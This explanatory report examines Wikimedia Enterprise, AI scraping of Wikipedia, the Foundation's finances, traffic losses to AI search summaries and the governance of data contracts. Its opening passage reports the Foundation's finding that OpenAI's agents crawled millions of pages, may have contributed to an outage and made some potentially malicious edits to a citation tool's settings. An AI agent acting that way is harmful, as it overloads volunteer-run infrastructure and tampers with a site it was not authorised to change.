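Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Foundation's resulting statement. The Foundation said it believed that OpenAI's agents had crawled millions of pages, mainly on Wikidata and Commons, and had sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the query service. It wrote that this traffic "may have contributed to a partial outage". It found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data, or that the agents had used its sites to coordinate with one another. Almost all the edits it found were tests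 in areas that general readers do not see, but a few, which it believed were potentially malicious, changed the settings of a citation tool.

Some reports made the link sound firmer than the Foundation did. *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI's rogue agents possibly tied to data service disruption* (2026), a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News, says that the agents' activity seemed to have triggered the disruption. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) keeps to the Foundation's wording, "may have contributed", which fits the evidence better. The engineers blamed "a pool of scrapers" in their log, so OpenAI's agents could have been one of several causes.

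The number of queries does not settle the matter either. Even 900,000 queries, spread evenly over the four days, would average fewer than three a second. They could still heavily burden the database if each took many seconds to process, or if most arrived together. It is unclear how demanding the agents' queries were, or how many they sent during the outage.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Reuters that the company appreciated the Foundation's "detailed findings" and was working with it to analyse the activity. He promised to share relevant information as the work went on. In his published remarks, he neither accepted nor denied that OpenAI's agents helped cause the outage.

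An Enterprise contract would probably not have prevented it, because Enterprise delivers articles and whole files and does not run queries like the one about composers. The Foundation asked for AI systems that the owners of non-profit websites can easily identify, so that the owners can choose how to deal with them. No data contract provides this by itself.

The spring limits did not prevent the outage either. It began about a month after the last of them was due to take effect. The query service had its own throttle, and the engineers concluded that a shared gateway would be a better place to throttle requests.

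### Does it make sense to pay now?

The limits make the paid service more attractive to a company that needs a lot of current data and is willing to identify itself. For example, a chatbot maker might be requesting hundreds of articles a second through the public APIs without giving its name. Identifying itself would raise its limit, but perhaps not enough. Tweed lists four ways to get more: approval as a bot from a wiki's volunteers, hosting on the Foundation's servers for volunteer tools, an Enterprise account, or a direct request to the Foundation. The first two are designed for people who help run the wikis, so in practice the company has to negotiate with the Foundation or pay for an Enterprise account.

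That was partly the intention. The announcement says the limits should help protect the volunteers' infrastructure from "high-volume commercial usage", and it recommends Enterprise for large volumes. The Foundation's draft plan for 2026–27 includes both stronger protection against bots and further growth in Enterprise revenue.

The Foundation both sets the limits on free access and sells a way to exceed them, so it has a reason to set them lower than necessary. There is little sign so far that it has done so. It did not restrict volunteers' bots or hosted tools, it offered free ways to get more access, and the outage in May confirmed that it had a real problem to solve. But it hasn't published the server load data outsiders would need to judge whether a limit is too strict.

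The pressure to pay is also uneven. A developer that only wants training text can download a dump without reaching an API limit. A scraper that the Foundation fails to recognise faces no pressure, and about 70% of abusive requests still got through, according to the July figures. The limits most affect companies that follow the rules, some of which might have paid anyway. Better detection of disguised crawlers would increase Enterprise's sales more than a lower limit for developers who identify themselves.

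The limits can also affect legitimate users. Tweed accepted that they might catch a few very fast volunteer bots and tools. Volunteers who run a program outside the Foundation's hosting may have to add a proper name or a login. This is a minor job for an experienced programmer, but an old tool that nobody maintains could stop working. The Foundation used to advise bots against logging in because it can serve more anonymous requests from its cache. It expected the extra logins to have no significant effect at current levels of use, and planned to improve caching for logged-in programs over the following year.

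Tori Noble, writing for Techdirt in June 2026, argues more broadly against restricting automated access to the web. Journalists use scraping to investigate discrimination, researchers use it to find security flaws, and the Internet Archive uses it to preserve pages that would otherwise disappear. Noble accepts that AI bots can strain websites or take them offline, but objects to owners restricting access to public pages because they fear losing advertising and licensing income.

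This criticism only partly applies to Wikipedia. The site has no advertising to protect, and the Foundation still gives away its text in bulk. A researcher who has to identify a program loses some convenience, and perhaps some privacy, but can still get the articles. Blocks are a greater danger because they can also shut out ordinary readers, according to the May 2025 session notes on Wikimedia Phabricator.

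Leaving the scrapers alone would harm legitimate users too. In the Signpost opinion piece *Crawlers, hogs and gorillas*, Smallbones (2025) complained that Wikipedia's pages had been loading more slowly for a year and blamed AI companies' bots. During the Wikidata outage, queries also failed for people the Foundation runs the service for, and stricter limits on the scrapers got it working again.

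## How much money do the deals bring in?

Wikimedia Enterprise had revenue of $8.3 million and a profit of $3.85 million in 2024–25, the latest year for which results appear to be public. The revenue was about 4% of the Wikimedia Foundation's total, and the profit would have paid for roughly a week of the Foundation's spending. The year ended on 30 June 2025, more than six months before the January announcement, so these figures exclude any of the newly named companies that signed later. The Foundation has not disclosed what any single customer pays.

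### The 2024–25 accounts

Enterprise's revenue rose by 148% in a year, and the service went from a loss to a profit. The figures below, in thousands of dollars, come from the Wikimedia Foundation's annual report on Enterprise.

| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3,351 | 8,298 |
| Hosting | 320 | 478 |
| Software amortisation | 432 | 591 |
| Customer support | 87 | 90 |
| Staff | 1,751 | 2,101 |
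| Contractors and professional services | 565 | 425 |
| Other operating costs, including overhead | 602 | 751 |
| Income tax | 25 | 8 |
| Net profit or loss | −432 | 3,854 |

The first three costs are for delivering the data, and came to about $1.2 million in 2024–25. After these costs, Enterprise kept 86 cents of every dollar of revenue. Amortisation spreads the cost of building software over the years in which the Foundation expects to use it. A program that cost $900,000 to write might appear as $300,000 a year for three years.

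Most of the remaining costs were for people. "Other operating costs" include a 15% overhead charge, which presumably covers Enterprise's share of Foundation-wide services such as accounting.

Enterprise took in $4.9 million more than the year before and spent less than $0.7 million more, or about 14 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Once the Foundation has built a stream of Wikipedia's edits for one customer, sending it to another costs little. If the companies that signed after June 2025 pay substantial fees, most of that money should be profit.

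The accounts don't list the cost of running Wikipedia itself separately. Enterprise pays for its own hosting, and its overhead charge may cover part of the cost of the servers and software that volunteers use. The $3.85 million therefore remained after the cost of delivering the data, and producing an encyclopedia costs far more.

The Foundation also reports that Enterprise has repaid the investment from its first three years. Between January 2022 and June 2025 it made a total profit of $646,000, which means it had lost about $3.2 million before 2024–25 and recovered all of it that year. The service launched a few months before January 2022, and it is unclear whether the calculation includes spending from those months.

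The tax bill fell from about $25,000 to $8,000 while revenue more than doubled. The Wikimedia Foundation says this is because only Enterprise's professional services are taxable, and it sold fewer of them. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for the same year lists $8,267,917 in royalties and $30,000 in service revenue. The two amounts add up to Enterprise's revenue to the nearest thousand dollars, so they are almost certainly the same money.

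Readers could take "royalties" to mean that companies were paying for the articles, which the Foundation doesn't own. The word more likely refers to payments for using the Foundation's own property, such as its software. US charities generally pay no income tax on royalties.

### What does one customer pay?

Enterprise had 13 commercial customers on its paid tier at the end of June 2025. Dividing $8.3 million by 13 gives about $638,000 per customer, but this is a poor guide to the price of a contract.

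Some of the 13 paid no money, because the Wikimedia Foundation included organisations that were trying out the service and others that gave "in-kind support", meaning goods or services instead of cash. The total is also a count on a single day. A customer that joined in June 2025 would have paid only a few weeks of fees, and one that left in May would have contributed to the revenue without being counted.

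The customers also vary greatly in size, from start-ups to Google. As a hypothetical example, suppose that of 13 customers, three were on free trials, two paid in kind, three large companies paid $2.5 million each and five small ones paid $160,000 each. Revenue would be $8.3 million and the average $638,000, although no customer paid anything close to that.

At most four customers could have paid $2 million or more in 2024–25, because five such payments would exceed the year's revenue. The phrase "multi-million dollar deals", which dpa used in January, could still be accurate for contracts that last several years, because a three-year contract worth $3 million would normally add $1 million to each year's revenue. Companies that signed later may also pay more.

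### Growth before the announcement

The large increase in revenue came before most people knew that Amazon or Meta was a customer. *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue* (Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe, 2025) quoted from Enterprise's public report in early December 2025, about six weeks before Wikipedia's birthday.

Amazon and Meta may well account for much of the increase, because they became customers before Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity. The other three may have signed too late to pay anything in that accounting year. The Foundation does not break down revenue by customer, so none of this is certain.

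The Foundation described the increase as consistent with projections published a year earlier. Some large contracts had probably been signed, or were close to it, when the Foundation projected that revenue would more than double. The service had brought in about $3.1 million in 2022, so there was no earlier trend of fast growth to extrapolate from.

The Foundation counted 13 customers in June 2025, two more than it named on its public list in January 2026. At least two of the 13 must have ended a trial, left, or stayed off the list for another reason, such as wanting anonymity.

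The 2025–26 accounts will give the first real indication of what the newer contracts are worth, since the Wikimedia Foundation plans to include everything signed after 30 June 2025. Its target for that year was to increase Enterprise's revenue by at least 10%, with an emphasis on AI. A 10% increase would bring revenue to about $9.1 million. This is a minimum, so it is a poor guide to what the Foundation expected.

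No such accounts appear to be public yet. In July 2026, *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* still gave Enterprise's annual revenue as $8.3 million and the Foundation's budget as $208.6 million. Some online summaries list the Foundation's 2026 revenue as $207.5 million and its expenses as $208.5 million. These look like planned amounts rather than audited results, because they nearly balance and are very close to the budget.

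### Donations, spending and hosting

Enterprise remains a small business inside a charity that depends on donations. Except for Enterprise's profit, the amounts below come from the Foundation's tax return for 2024–25.

| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Donations and grants received | 187.6 |
| Total revenue | 205.4 |
| Total spending | 189.7 |
| Salaries and benefits | 108.9 |
| Grants to others | 29.0 |
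| Fees for processing donations | 8.3 |
| Royalties and service revenue (Enterprise) | 8.3 |
| Enterprise's net profit | 3.9 |

Donations and grants made up 91% of revenue. They grew by $13.1 million in the year, more than Enterprise's entire revenue. The Foundation paid about as much in fees to process donations as it received from all Enterprise customers.

Fundraising brought in money more cheaply than Enterprise did. The Foundation spent $21.8 million to raise $187.6 million, or about 12 cents per dollar, while Enterprise spent about 53 cents per dollar of revenue. The comparison is a little unfair to Enterprise, which has to deliver a product. Its costs per dollar should also fall if it gains more customers, as they did in 2024–25.

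The profit is more significant compared with the Foundation's other steady income. The Wikimedia Endowment, a separate charity that invests donations for the long term, provided $3.4 million in 2024–25, according to the Wikimedia Foundation (2026). The Endowment may spend up to 4% of its average assets each year. At that rate, an endowment would need about $96 million to provide as much as Enterprise earned in profit. However, an endowment's income doesn't depend on a few technology companies renewing their contracts.

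Enterprise's profit would also have covered Wikipedia's hosting bill. The Wikimedia Foundation spent about $3.1 million on internet hosting in 2023–24, and this appears to have risen to about $3.5 million the following year. But hosting is only a small part of the cost of keeping Wikipedia online. The Foundation owns its servers, so much of their cost appears in its accounts as depreciation, and the engineers' pay appears under salaries. The tax return lists $85.8 million in total technology spending, including product development and legal support.

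Nobody outside the Foundation can work out whether Enterprise covers the cost of bots, because the Foundation has not put a price on the time its engineers spend finding and blocking scrapers. Enterprise's profit would be enough to pay the whole hosting bill, and bots are responsible for only part of that bill.

The contracts may also save the Wikimedia Foundation money. The foundation, which sells the Enterprise service, wrote that long-term customers had helped to reduce "the technical and financial burden of scraping". Its report gives no amount for the saving.

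Enterprise's profit would have to grow almost fiftyfold to replace donations altogether. The Foundation does not plan to try this, and a policy limits Enterprise to 30% of the Foundation's revenue.

### Why Reddit and The New York Times can charge more

Other websites and publishers reportedly earn far more from a single AI company. In February 2024, Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year. That would be about seven times what Enterprise received from all its customers. In July 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon would pay The New York Times between $20 million and $25 million a year. The exact terms of both deals may differ from these reports.

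Amazon is also an Enterprise customer. It cannot have paid the Foundation more than $8.3 million in 2024–25, and it almost certainly paid much less, since Google and others were paying too. A newspaper with far fewer articles than Wikipedia therefore gets several times as much from Amazon.

The main reason is that the newspaper sells permission to use its articles. How much Amazon will pay depends on how useful the articles are to its products and how likely Amazon would be to lose in court if it used them without permission. If judges decide that training on news articles is fair use, permission to train on them will be worth less.

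Enterprise's customers already have permission to use Wikipedia's content, so they compare Enterprise's price with the cost of doing the same work themselves. Suppose a company would have to spend $900,000 a year on three engineers and some servers to maintain an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia from the free sources. It would have little commercial reason to pay Enterprise much more than that, even if Wikipedia added $50 million a year to the value of its chatbot. It might pay something extra for reliability, or for the good publicity of supporting Wikipedia.

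The price of an Enterprise contract is therefore a poor measure of what Wikipedia is worth to AI companies. The difference between Reddit's price and Enterprise's also isn't the price of permission to use the content, because part of the $60 million Google pays Reddit is for delivering the data.

The spring 2026 limits on API requests may let Enterprise charge more, because a company may now need more engineers to maintain its own copy of Wikipedia.

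### The December 2026 donation appeal

In December 2026, Wikipedia ran a banner asking UK readers for donations and warning that rising hardware costs were making the site more expensive to run. Critics on social media asked why the Foundation needed the money when it had $328 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (2026). The Foundation answered that it needed continuing reader support to pay for infrastructure, security and automated traffic.

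The source of the $328 million figure is unclear. IBTimes UK calls it "reserves" in the headline and "assets" in a photo caption. Reserves usually means money set aside for emergencies, while total assets also include equipment and money that the Foundation needs to pay its bills. At the end of June 2025, the Foundation had total assets of $310.8 million and net assets, after subtracting what it owed, of $296.6 million. The $328 million figure may come from more recent accounts.

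The critics are right that the Foundation was in no immediate financial danger. In June 2025 its net assets equalled about 19 months of spending, although it might not have been able to turn all of them into cash. It had received $15.6 million more than it spent that year. These figures exclude the Endowment, which held about $169 million.

Hardware costs alone are a weak reason to worry about the Foundation's finances. Hosting and depreciation came to about $8 million in 2024–25, and doubling both would have used up only about half of that year's surplus. Those accounts are 17 months older than the appeal, though, and the Foundation may have had to buy expensive servers since then. Depreciation would spread the cost over several years, but the Foundation would have to pay at once.

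The Wikimedia Foundation's investment income of $7.2 million was about twice its hosting bill but less than a tenth of its spending on technology. Some critics even argue that the Foundation could run Wikipedia on its investments, but the site would not keep working for long without engineers. It is more reasonable to disagree about how much the Foundation should spend beyond running the site. The Foundation counts 77% of its spending as work that directly serves its mission, including technology and grants. Someone who wants donations to pay only for Wikipedia's website may object to some of those grants even if the Foundation manages them well.

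The Foundation wrote in its report on Enterprise that when large companies pay for their heavy use, donations do not have to "subsidize their business requirements". In December 2026 it was still asking readers to help with the cost of bots. Both statements can be true if much of the automated traffic comes from companies that don't pay, or from customers that continue to scrape. Donors can't tell how much of their money is spent on serving AI companies unless the Foundation publishes the cost of serving each group.

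## Are AI products taking Wikipedia's readers and volunteers?

AI products are taking some of Wikipedia's readers, but there is little evidence so far that they are driving away its volunteers. Human page views fell by about 8% in 2025 and by nearly 12% in the first five months of 2026. One cause is probably Google's AI summaries, which cut English Wikipedia's visits from search engines by about 5% in 2024. Some readers become editors and donors, so Wikipedia could lose more from AI products than AI companies pay for its data, but nobody appears to have measured that loss.

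### From reader to editor or donor

Suppose someone searches for a moth they found in the kitchen. If they open the Wikipedia article, they may notice a mistake and correct it, or see a fundraising banner and give $10. If Google or a chatbot answers the question itself, they don't see the edit button or the banner.

Very few readers donate or edit. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation estimates that Wikipedia has 1.5 billion readers a month, 7.7 million donors and 273,000 editors. That is about one donor for every 195 readers and one editor for every 5,500. These ratios are not the odds that a reader will donate or edit, because the Foundation counts devices as readers, and its reader figure covers a month while its donor figure covers a year.

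The worry is that AI answers reduce visits to Wikipedia, that fewer visits mean fewer new editors and donors, and that Wikipedia gets worse as a result. Researchers have measured how Google's summaries affect visits. They have also tracked the number of edits and editors, but not how many editors Wikipedia loses for a given drop in visits. There seem to be no estimates of the effect on donations or article quality.

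Wikipedia might lose few editors for each visit it loses to AI. AI answers most easily replace visits by people who want a single fact, and those people are probably less likely to edit than someone who reads for an hour. Still, many editors may have started as casual readers.

### The fall in page views

In October 2025 the Foundation reported that human page views from March to August were 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*.

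Wikipedia's readership seemed to be growing before the Foundation improved its bot detection. In May 2025, page views that it attributed to people were 9% higher than a year earlier, and those from Brazil had risen from 275 million to 1.5 billion, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rise in May 2025 unique devices and reader metrics* (2025). Brazil's increase alone could explain nearly all the apparent growth, since 1.2 billion views is about 8% of a typical month's views worldwide. The increase turned out to come from bots, and after the Foundation reclassified those views, its figures showed that readership had declined.

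The 8% figure does not appear to be specific to English Wikipedia. Computing mentions no language edition, and *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026) gives the same percentage for all Wikipedias over the whole of 2025. The white paper is a project of the think tank Open Future and Wikimedia CH, the Swiss association of Wikipedia supporters.

It also gives the latest figures, which show human page views down by an average of 11.7% from January to May 2026. In May they fell to 12.4 billion, the lowest monthly total since the current records began in 2015. That is 400 million a day, about a fifth below the ten-year average of 508 million.

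Bots may still distort these counts. Volunteers noticed an unexplained jump in views of Latin-alphabet Wikipedias from 1 November 2025, and one complained that the figures for January 2026 were "even worse" (Wikimedia Phabricator's *Sudden traffic increase on 1 November 2025*). Human readership has fallen by more than 11.7% if bots caused that jump and are still in the totals, but the real fall is smaller if the Foundation filtered bots more strictly in 2026 than in 2025.

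The Foundation blamed the decline on generative AI and social media, and particularly on search engines that answer questions directly. The largest change is in search. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that search engines' share of human traffic fell from 48% in 2022 to 36% in 2025, and that a 22% fall in visits from Google explains virtually all of the decline in human traffic. A 22% fall in search visits, with everything else unchanged, would reduce the share only to about 42%, so the two figures probably measure different things.

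The Wikimedia Foundation puts Wikipedia's dependence on Google much higher, writing that nearly 90% of visitors have historically come from Google. The figures may differ because one counts visitors and the other counts page views. Someone who comes from Google and then follows two links has viewed three pages, but only the first view came from a search engine.

### The same articles in three languages

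Search visits can fall for reasons other than AI, such as people searching less. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, tried to isolate the effect of AI Overviews, the written answers that Google places above its usual links. Google made them a default part of search in the United States in May 2024, but only began doing so in the European Union in early 2025.

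Wikipedia's public traffic data do not show readers' countries, so the researchers used language as a substitute. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while readers of the German and French editions are mostly in Europe. The researchers matched 499,927 English articles with their German versions and 530,873 with their French versions, then compared monthly visits from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024.

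In the German comparison, an average English article received 4,222.1 search visits a month before May 2024 and 3,559.1 afterwards, a fall of 15.7%. But its German version also lost visits, going from 624.5 to 556.8, or 10.8%. The researchers attribute to AI Overviews only the amount by which English did worse:

(3,559.1 / 4,222.1) ÷ (556.8 / 624.5) ≈ 0.9455,

or a fall of 5.45%. The same calculation with French gives 4.82%. Most of the fall in English search visits therefore had other causes. One may be the time of year, since the months before the change were mostly in winter and those after it included the summer.

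The average of the two estimates implies about 100 million fewer search visits to English Wikipedia each month. Wikipedia is among the sources that AI Overviews cite most often, but any visits it gained from those links were too few to make up for the loss.

Assuming that summaries generally reduce visits, the effect on people who saw one must have been larger, because Google showed summaries for only some searches and many readers of English Wikipedia lived in countries that did not have them yet. If American readers accounted for the whole effect, their search visits would have fallen by about 13%. That estimate is probably too high, because Google extended the feature to other countries later in 2024.

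The comparison works only if English and German search visits would otherwise have changed at the same rate. To test this, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan pretended that the summaries had arrived in March 2024, and found no significant fall. Their estimates stayed at about 5.5% and 4.9% when they tried different values for articles with fewer than ten search visits a month, whose exact counts Wikimedia does not publish.

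Another check is less reassuring. The gap between the languages had already moved a little before May 2024, for reasons unrelated to AI Overviews, so the researchers tested how much similar movement afterwards would undermine their result. The German result holds if such movement each month was up to 40% of the largest monthly change seen before May, and the French result holds up to 35%. The researchers consider this considerable robustness, but beyond those limits they can't rule out that AI Overviews had no effect.

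The French estimate could also be too low. English articles had been gaining on their French versions before May 2024. Assuming that trend would otherwise have continued, the summaries reduced English Wikipedia's search visits by 10% to 11%. A comparison with 315,054 Japanese articles puts the fall at 16.5%. However, it covers only three months after the American launch, and Japanese Wikipedia has a very different readership, so the researchers treat it as evidence only that visits fell.

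### Google's objection

*What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, Google argues more broadly that its AI summaries make searching easier and direct people to helpful pages, which may lead to more searches and more traffic overall.

Referrals are a good measure of whether Google sends Wikipedia fewer readers, though not of whether people are better off. Someone who gets the right answer in two seconds may be glad not to have clicked, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan accept that their results don't measure this.

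In a two-week experiment by Agarwal and Sen with about 1,000 volunteers, AI Overviews cut clicks to publishers by 40% without making people rate their searches as better or easier. These are the two researchers' figures, as reported in *No Cure Without Evidence?* by Radsch (2026), who wants regulators to act against Google. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) covers what appears to be an updated version of the same experiment. Visitors stayed about as long on the sites they reached with or without the summaries, and were about as likely to go back and search again. This is evidence against the idea that the people who still click are more interested, which might have made the summaries less harmful.

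The Pew Research Center studied ordinary Google use without changing what people saw. People ended their browsing session after 26% of the result pages with an AI summary, compared with 16% of those without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits. The difference in how often sessions ended is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because Google may show summaries more often for simple questions, after which people would have stopped browsing sooner anyway.

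### Chatbots, and why the estimates differ

Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied ChatGPT rather than search engines, comparing Wikipedia articles that closely resembled what ChatGPT would write on a subject with articles that did not. Readers have less reason to open an article if a chatbot can give them much the same information. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, recent and popular articles that resembled ChatGPT's output lost more views than the others after its launch in November 2022. The evidence that people also edited them less was weaker.

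This comparison could be misleading because ChatGPT may be best at imitating articles on settled, well-documented subjects, and interest in those could have been fading already. The study also shows only a difference between two groups of articles, not Wikipedia's total loss to chatbots.

The published figures range from 5% to 40% mainly because they measure different things:

| What fell | Comparison | Fall |
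|---|---|---|
| Human page views of Wikipedia | March–August 2025 with the same months of 2024 | 8% |
| Human page views of all Wikipedias | January–May 2026 with a year earlier | 11.7% |
| Estimated visits to wikipedia.org | March 2025 with March 2022 | 22.7% |
| Search visits to English articles | Change relative to German or French, May–December 2024 | 5.45% or 4.82% |
| Clicks from Google to publishers | People with and without AI Overviews, over two weeks | 40% |

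The 22.7% figure comes from the analytics company Similarweb, as cited in DataReportal's *Digital 2025*. It covers three years, or about 8% a year, which is close to the Foundation's figure for 2025. Both figures reflect every reason people might visit less, such as watching short videos instead.

The 5% estimate covers one product's effect on one source of traffic during the product's first eight months. Any effect that ChatGPT had equally on English, German and French readers would not show up in the comparison. The loss of 100 million visits a month equals only about 1.3% of English Wikipedia's usual page views, although each lost visit might also have led to views of other articles. The two language-based estimates can therefore explain an 8% fall in total views only if other causes contributed or the effect grew much larger once Google showed summaries to more people.

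The experiment's 40% is compatible with the 5%. As a hypothetical example, suppose a summary cuts clicks by 40% whenever it appears, Google shows one for a third of the American searches that would have led to Wikipedia, and Americans make 40% of all such searches. The total fall would be

0.40 × 1/3 × 0.40 ≈ 5.3%.

Some industry estimates are higher still. EMARKETER's *Google denies that AI Overviews harm referral traffic, but data says otherwise* lists drops of 34.5% to about 79%. These are drops in how often people click results when a summary is present, not in a website's total traffic. The highest figure is for sites that used to rank first and now appear below a summary.

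### Are volunteers leaving?

Fewer people are joining Wikipedia, but the decline began long before chatbots. New registrations fell by 36%, from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, according to an essay in The Signpost. Editing has not yet declined, and the number of edits rose by 37%. The essay attributes the fall in readership mainly to a change of generation, with younger people scrolling through fragments instead of searching. It argues that AI is speeding up the decline but probably isn't the main cause.

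Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) used English Wikipedia's history from 2001 to July 2025 to check whether editing changed after ChatGPT's launch. They counted edits, editors and newcomers on articles and on the pages where volunteers discuss articles and make rules. They found some short-term changes, but little evidence that generative AI had fundamentally changed existing trends.

Some of those trends were unhealthy. Volunteers were taking less part in discussions and rule-making relative to writing articles, and a shrinking core of editors was doing a growing share of these activities. Losing a few dozen people could hurt such a community more than its total number of editors would suggest.

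The study ends before readership fell steeply in early 2026, so it cannot rule out a later effect. A casual reader may take years to become a regular editor, so the loss of readers in 2025 might not affect the number of experienced volunteers until 2030. Losing an audience can also discourage existing editors. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note that earlier research, including a natural experiment on Chinese Wikipedia, suggests that contributors' motivation depends partly on how many people read their work.

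Tarkowski and Valdelli point to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, as a warning. At its peak it received more than 200,000 questions a month, and the number has fallen by over 75% since AI coding tools appeared in late 2022. Stack Overflow loses a contributor when someone asks a chatbot instead, because the questions are part of its content. The comparison is imperfect because Wikipedia's editors don't need readers' questions to write articles.

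AI can also help volunteers do more. An editor of Korean Wikipedia built WikiVault, a tool that translates English articles with a language model and prepares them for publication. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 55 people used the tool in its first ten months, but they produced 11.1% of new articles and 27% of the text added. One of the researchers belongs to Wikimedia Korea, which supported the tool. The users were mostly experienced editors already, so WikiVault mainly helped a few existing volunteers write more and did little to replace missing newcomers.

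WikiVault also created more work for volunteers, who could not review the new articles as fast as its users produced them and eventually limited its use. This work can overwhelm smaller communities. Editors of four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, Tarkowski and Valdelli report. In September 2025, the administrators of Greenlandic Wikipedia closed it because they believed AI-generated text was harming the language.

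### How small a fall in donations would cancel the profit?

The following is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose Enterprise's annual profit stays at $3.85 million, its level in 2024–25, while donations fall from that year's $187.6 million. The fall that would cancel the profit is

3.85 / 187.6 ≈ 2.1%.

That would be the equivalent of losing about 160,000 of the Foundation's 7.7 million donors, if they gave average amounts.

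If donations fell by 8%, as page views did, the Foundation would lose about $15 million a year, nearly four times Enterprise's profit. But AI would not have caused all of that loss. In 2024, AI Overviews reduced search visits to English Wikipedia by 100 million a month, about 0.65% of the page views of all Wikipedias. If donations fell by 0.65%, the Foundation would lose about $1.2 million, which Enterprise's profit would easily cover.

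Donations do not follow page views this closely, and they rose in 2024–25. The Foundation also emails past donors, so it can keep receiving money from people who now rarely visit the site. A shortage of new donors might therefore take several years to show up in its accounts.

### Repairing the cycle

Tarkowski and Valdelli call the old arrangement between Wikipedia and search engines a "knowledge loop". Google sent readers to Wikipedia and, before becoming an Enterprise customer, gave the Foundation more than $10 million. But Google had never promised to do either, and Wikipedia could not object in 2012 when Google started showing facts from its articles directly in search results.

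Publishers across the web now get fewer visitors for each page Google crawls. Google crawled two pages for every visitor it sent to a publisher in 2020 and 18 by mid-2025, according to Cloudflare figures that Tarkowski and Valdelli cite.

They fear that Wikipedia will become a "dark commons", a resource that AI products use constantly but their users hardly notice. They reject both closing Wikipedia off and trusting that free reuse will work out well. They describe Enterprise as a crucial first step towards a fairer exchange, and want AI companies to give credit, explain how they use the material and contribute something besides money. For example, a company could tell volunteer editors which subjects its users ask about most and which answers they rate poorly, so that the editors could improve the articles people need.

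This last proposal would help volunteers even if no readers returned, though companies may be reluctant to share data that competitors would also want. Better credit may bring back fewer readers than its supporters hope, since people in the Pew study almost never clicked the links in Google's summaries.

The white paper also recommends that Wikimedia help set technical standards for AI agents and support public-interest models such as Switzerland's Apertus and the Olmo family. Its most ambitious proposal is for Wikimedia and its partners to build their own AI service by 2030. The service could invite users to correct an article or donate, which Google has little reason to do. But readers would still get many answers without visiting the article, and the service would have to draw users away from far richer companies.

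The Wikimedia Foundation has more modest plans for 2026–27. It wants more people to reach Wikipedia through its mobile apps and through websites other than Google. It also intends to make editing on a phone easier and give newcomers personalised dashboards that suggest what to do next, and it hopes to persuade more casual readers to return, edit and donate. If the number of readers fell by 8%, a small rise in the ratio of donors to readers, from 0.51% to about 0.56%, would keep the number of donors the same.

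## Who controls the deals, and what do critics say?

The Wikimedia Foundation's staff negotiate the contracts, and its Board of Trustees gets advance notice of large or unusual ones. A May 2025 policy caps commercial income at 30% of the Foundation's revenue. That would have allowed about $63 million in 2024–25, when Enterprise earned $8.3 million. Some critics fear that AI companies will gain influence over Wikipedia, while others want them to pay far more or want volunteers to control the money. The cap prevents the Foundation from getting most of its revenue from sales, but it would allow heavy dependence on a single customer, and the contracts remain secret.

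### What the rules require

In October 2021, the month Enterprise launched, the Board stated in its principles for the new income that the Wikimedia Foundation should stay financially independent. A broader Commercial Sales and Contracts Policy, which the Foundation last updated on 28 May 2025, has since replaced those principles. The policy covers merchandise as well as data and binds Wikimedia LLC, the Foundation's for-profit subsidiary for Enterprise.

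Tax is one reason for the ceiling. The Wikimedia Foundation pays no income tax on most of its revenue because it is a charity, and a charity that got most of its income from trade could lose that status. The policy contains no legal threshold, only the aim of keeping sales "consistent with a non-profit organization". The Foundation also wants to protect its independence by continuing to get most of its money from small donations by millions of readers.

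Total revenue in 2024–25 was $208.6 million, according to Orlowitz (2026), in *Big Tech's Anti-Labor Playbook Has Come for Wikipedia*. The ceiling was therefore

0.30 × 208.6 ≈ $62.6 million.

Enterprise used about 13% of that and could have earned another $54 million, less whatever the merchandise store took in. (The slightly lower total in the Foundation's tax return would put the ceiling at $61.6 million.)

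In practice there is more room, because every extra dollar from Enterprise also raises the total. If the Foundation's other income stayed at $200.3 million, Enterprise's revenue *E* would reach the limit when

*E* / (*E* + 200.3) = 0.30,

which gives about $86 million, or ten times its 2024–25 revenue. The ceiling also drops when donations drop, just when the Foundation would most want to sell more. If Enterprise earned $60 million and other income fell below $140 million, the Foundation would exceed the limit without signing a single new contract.

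The Foundation reviews every company that wants the paid tier to assess whether the contract could put human rights at risk. A customer might, for example, want fast edit data to trace volunteers who write about a repressive government. The Foundation's annual report on Enterprise doesn't give the number of rejected applicants. A company that expected to fail could still use the free downloads, which don't require this review.

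The Board hears in advance only about exceptional contracts, such as those with a high price, non-standard terms or a risk to the Foundation's reputation. There is no dollar threshold, so the Foundation's managers judge which contracts the trustees need to see. The trustees then usually have seven business days to respond. Customers may stay anonymous, although the Foundation prefers to name them. The Foundation must publish Enterprise's revenue and expenses at least once a year.

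The policy gives volunteers no role in approving contracts or changing the ceiling, so they can oppose a contract only indirectly, by electing some of the trustees. That influence is weak. In 2025 the Board removed two candidates from the ballot before the vote, a step that Oltrepier and colleagues called unprecedented. Volunteers then elected Bobby Shabangu and Michał Buczyński. Shabangu won with 2,258 votes, in a movement with about 265,000 volunteers a month.

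### Could a customer gain influence?

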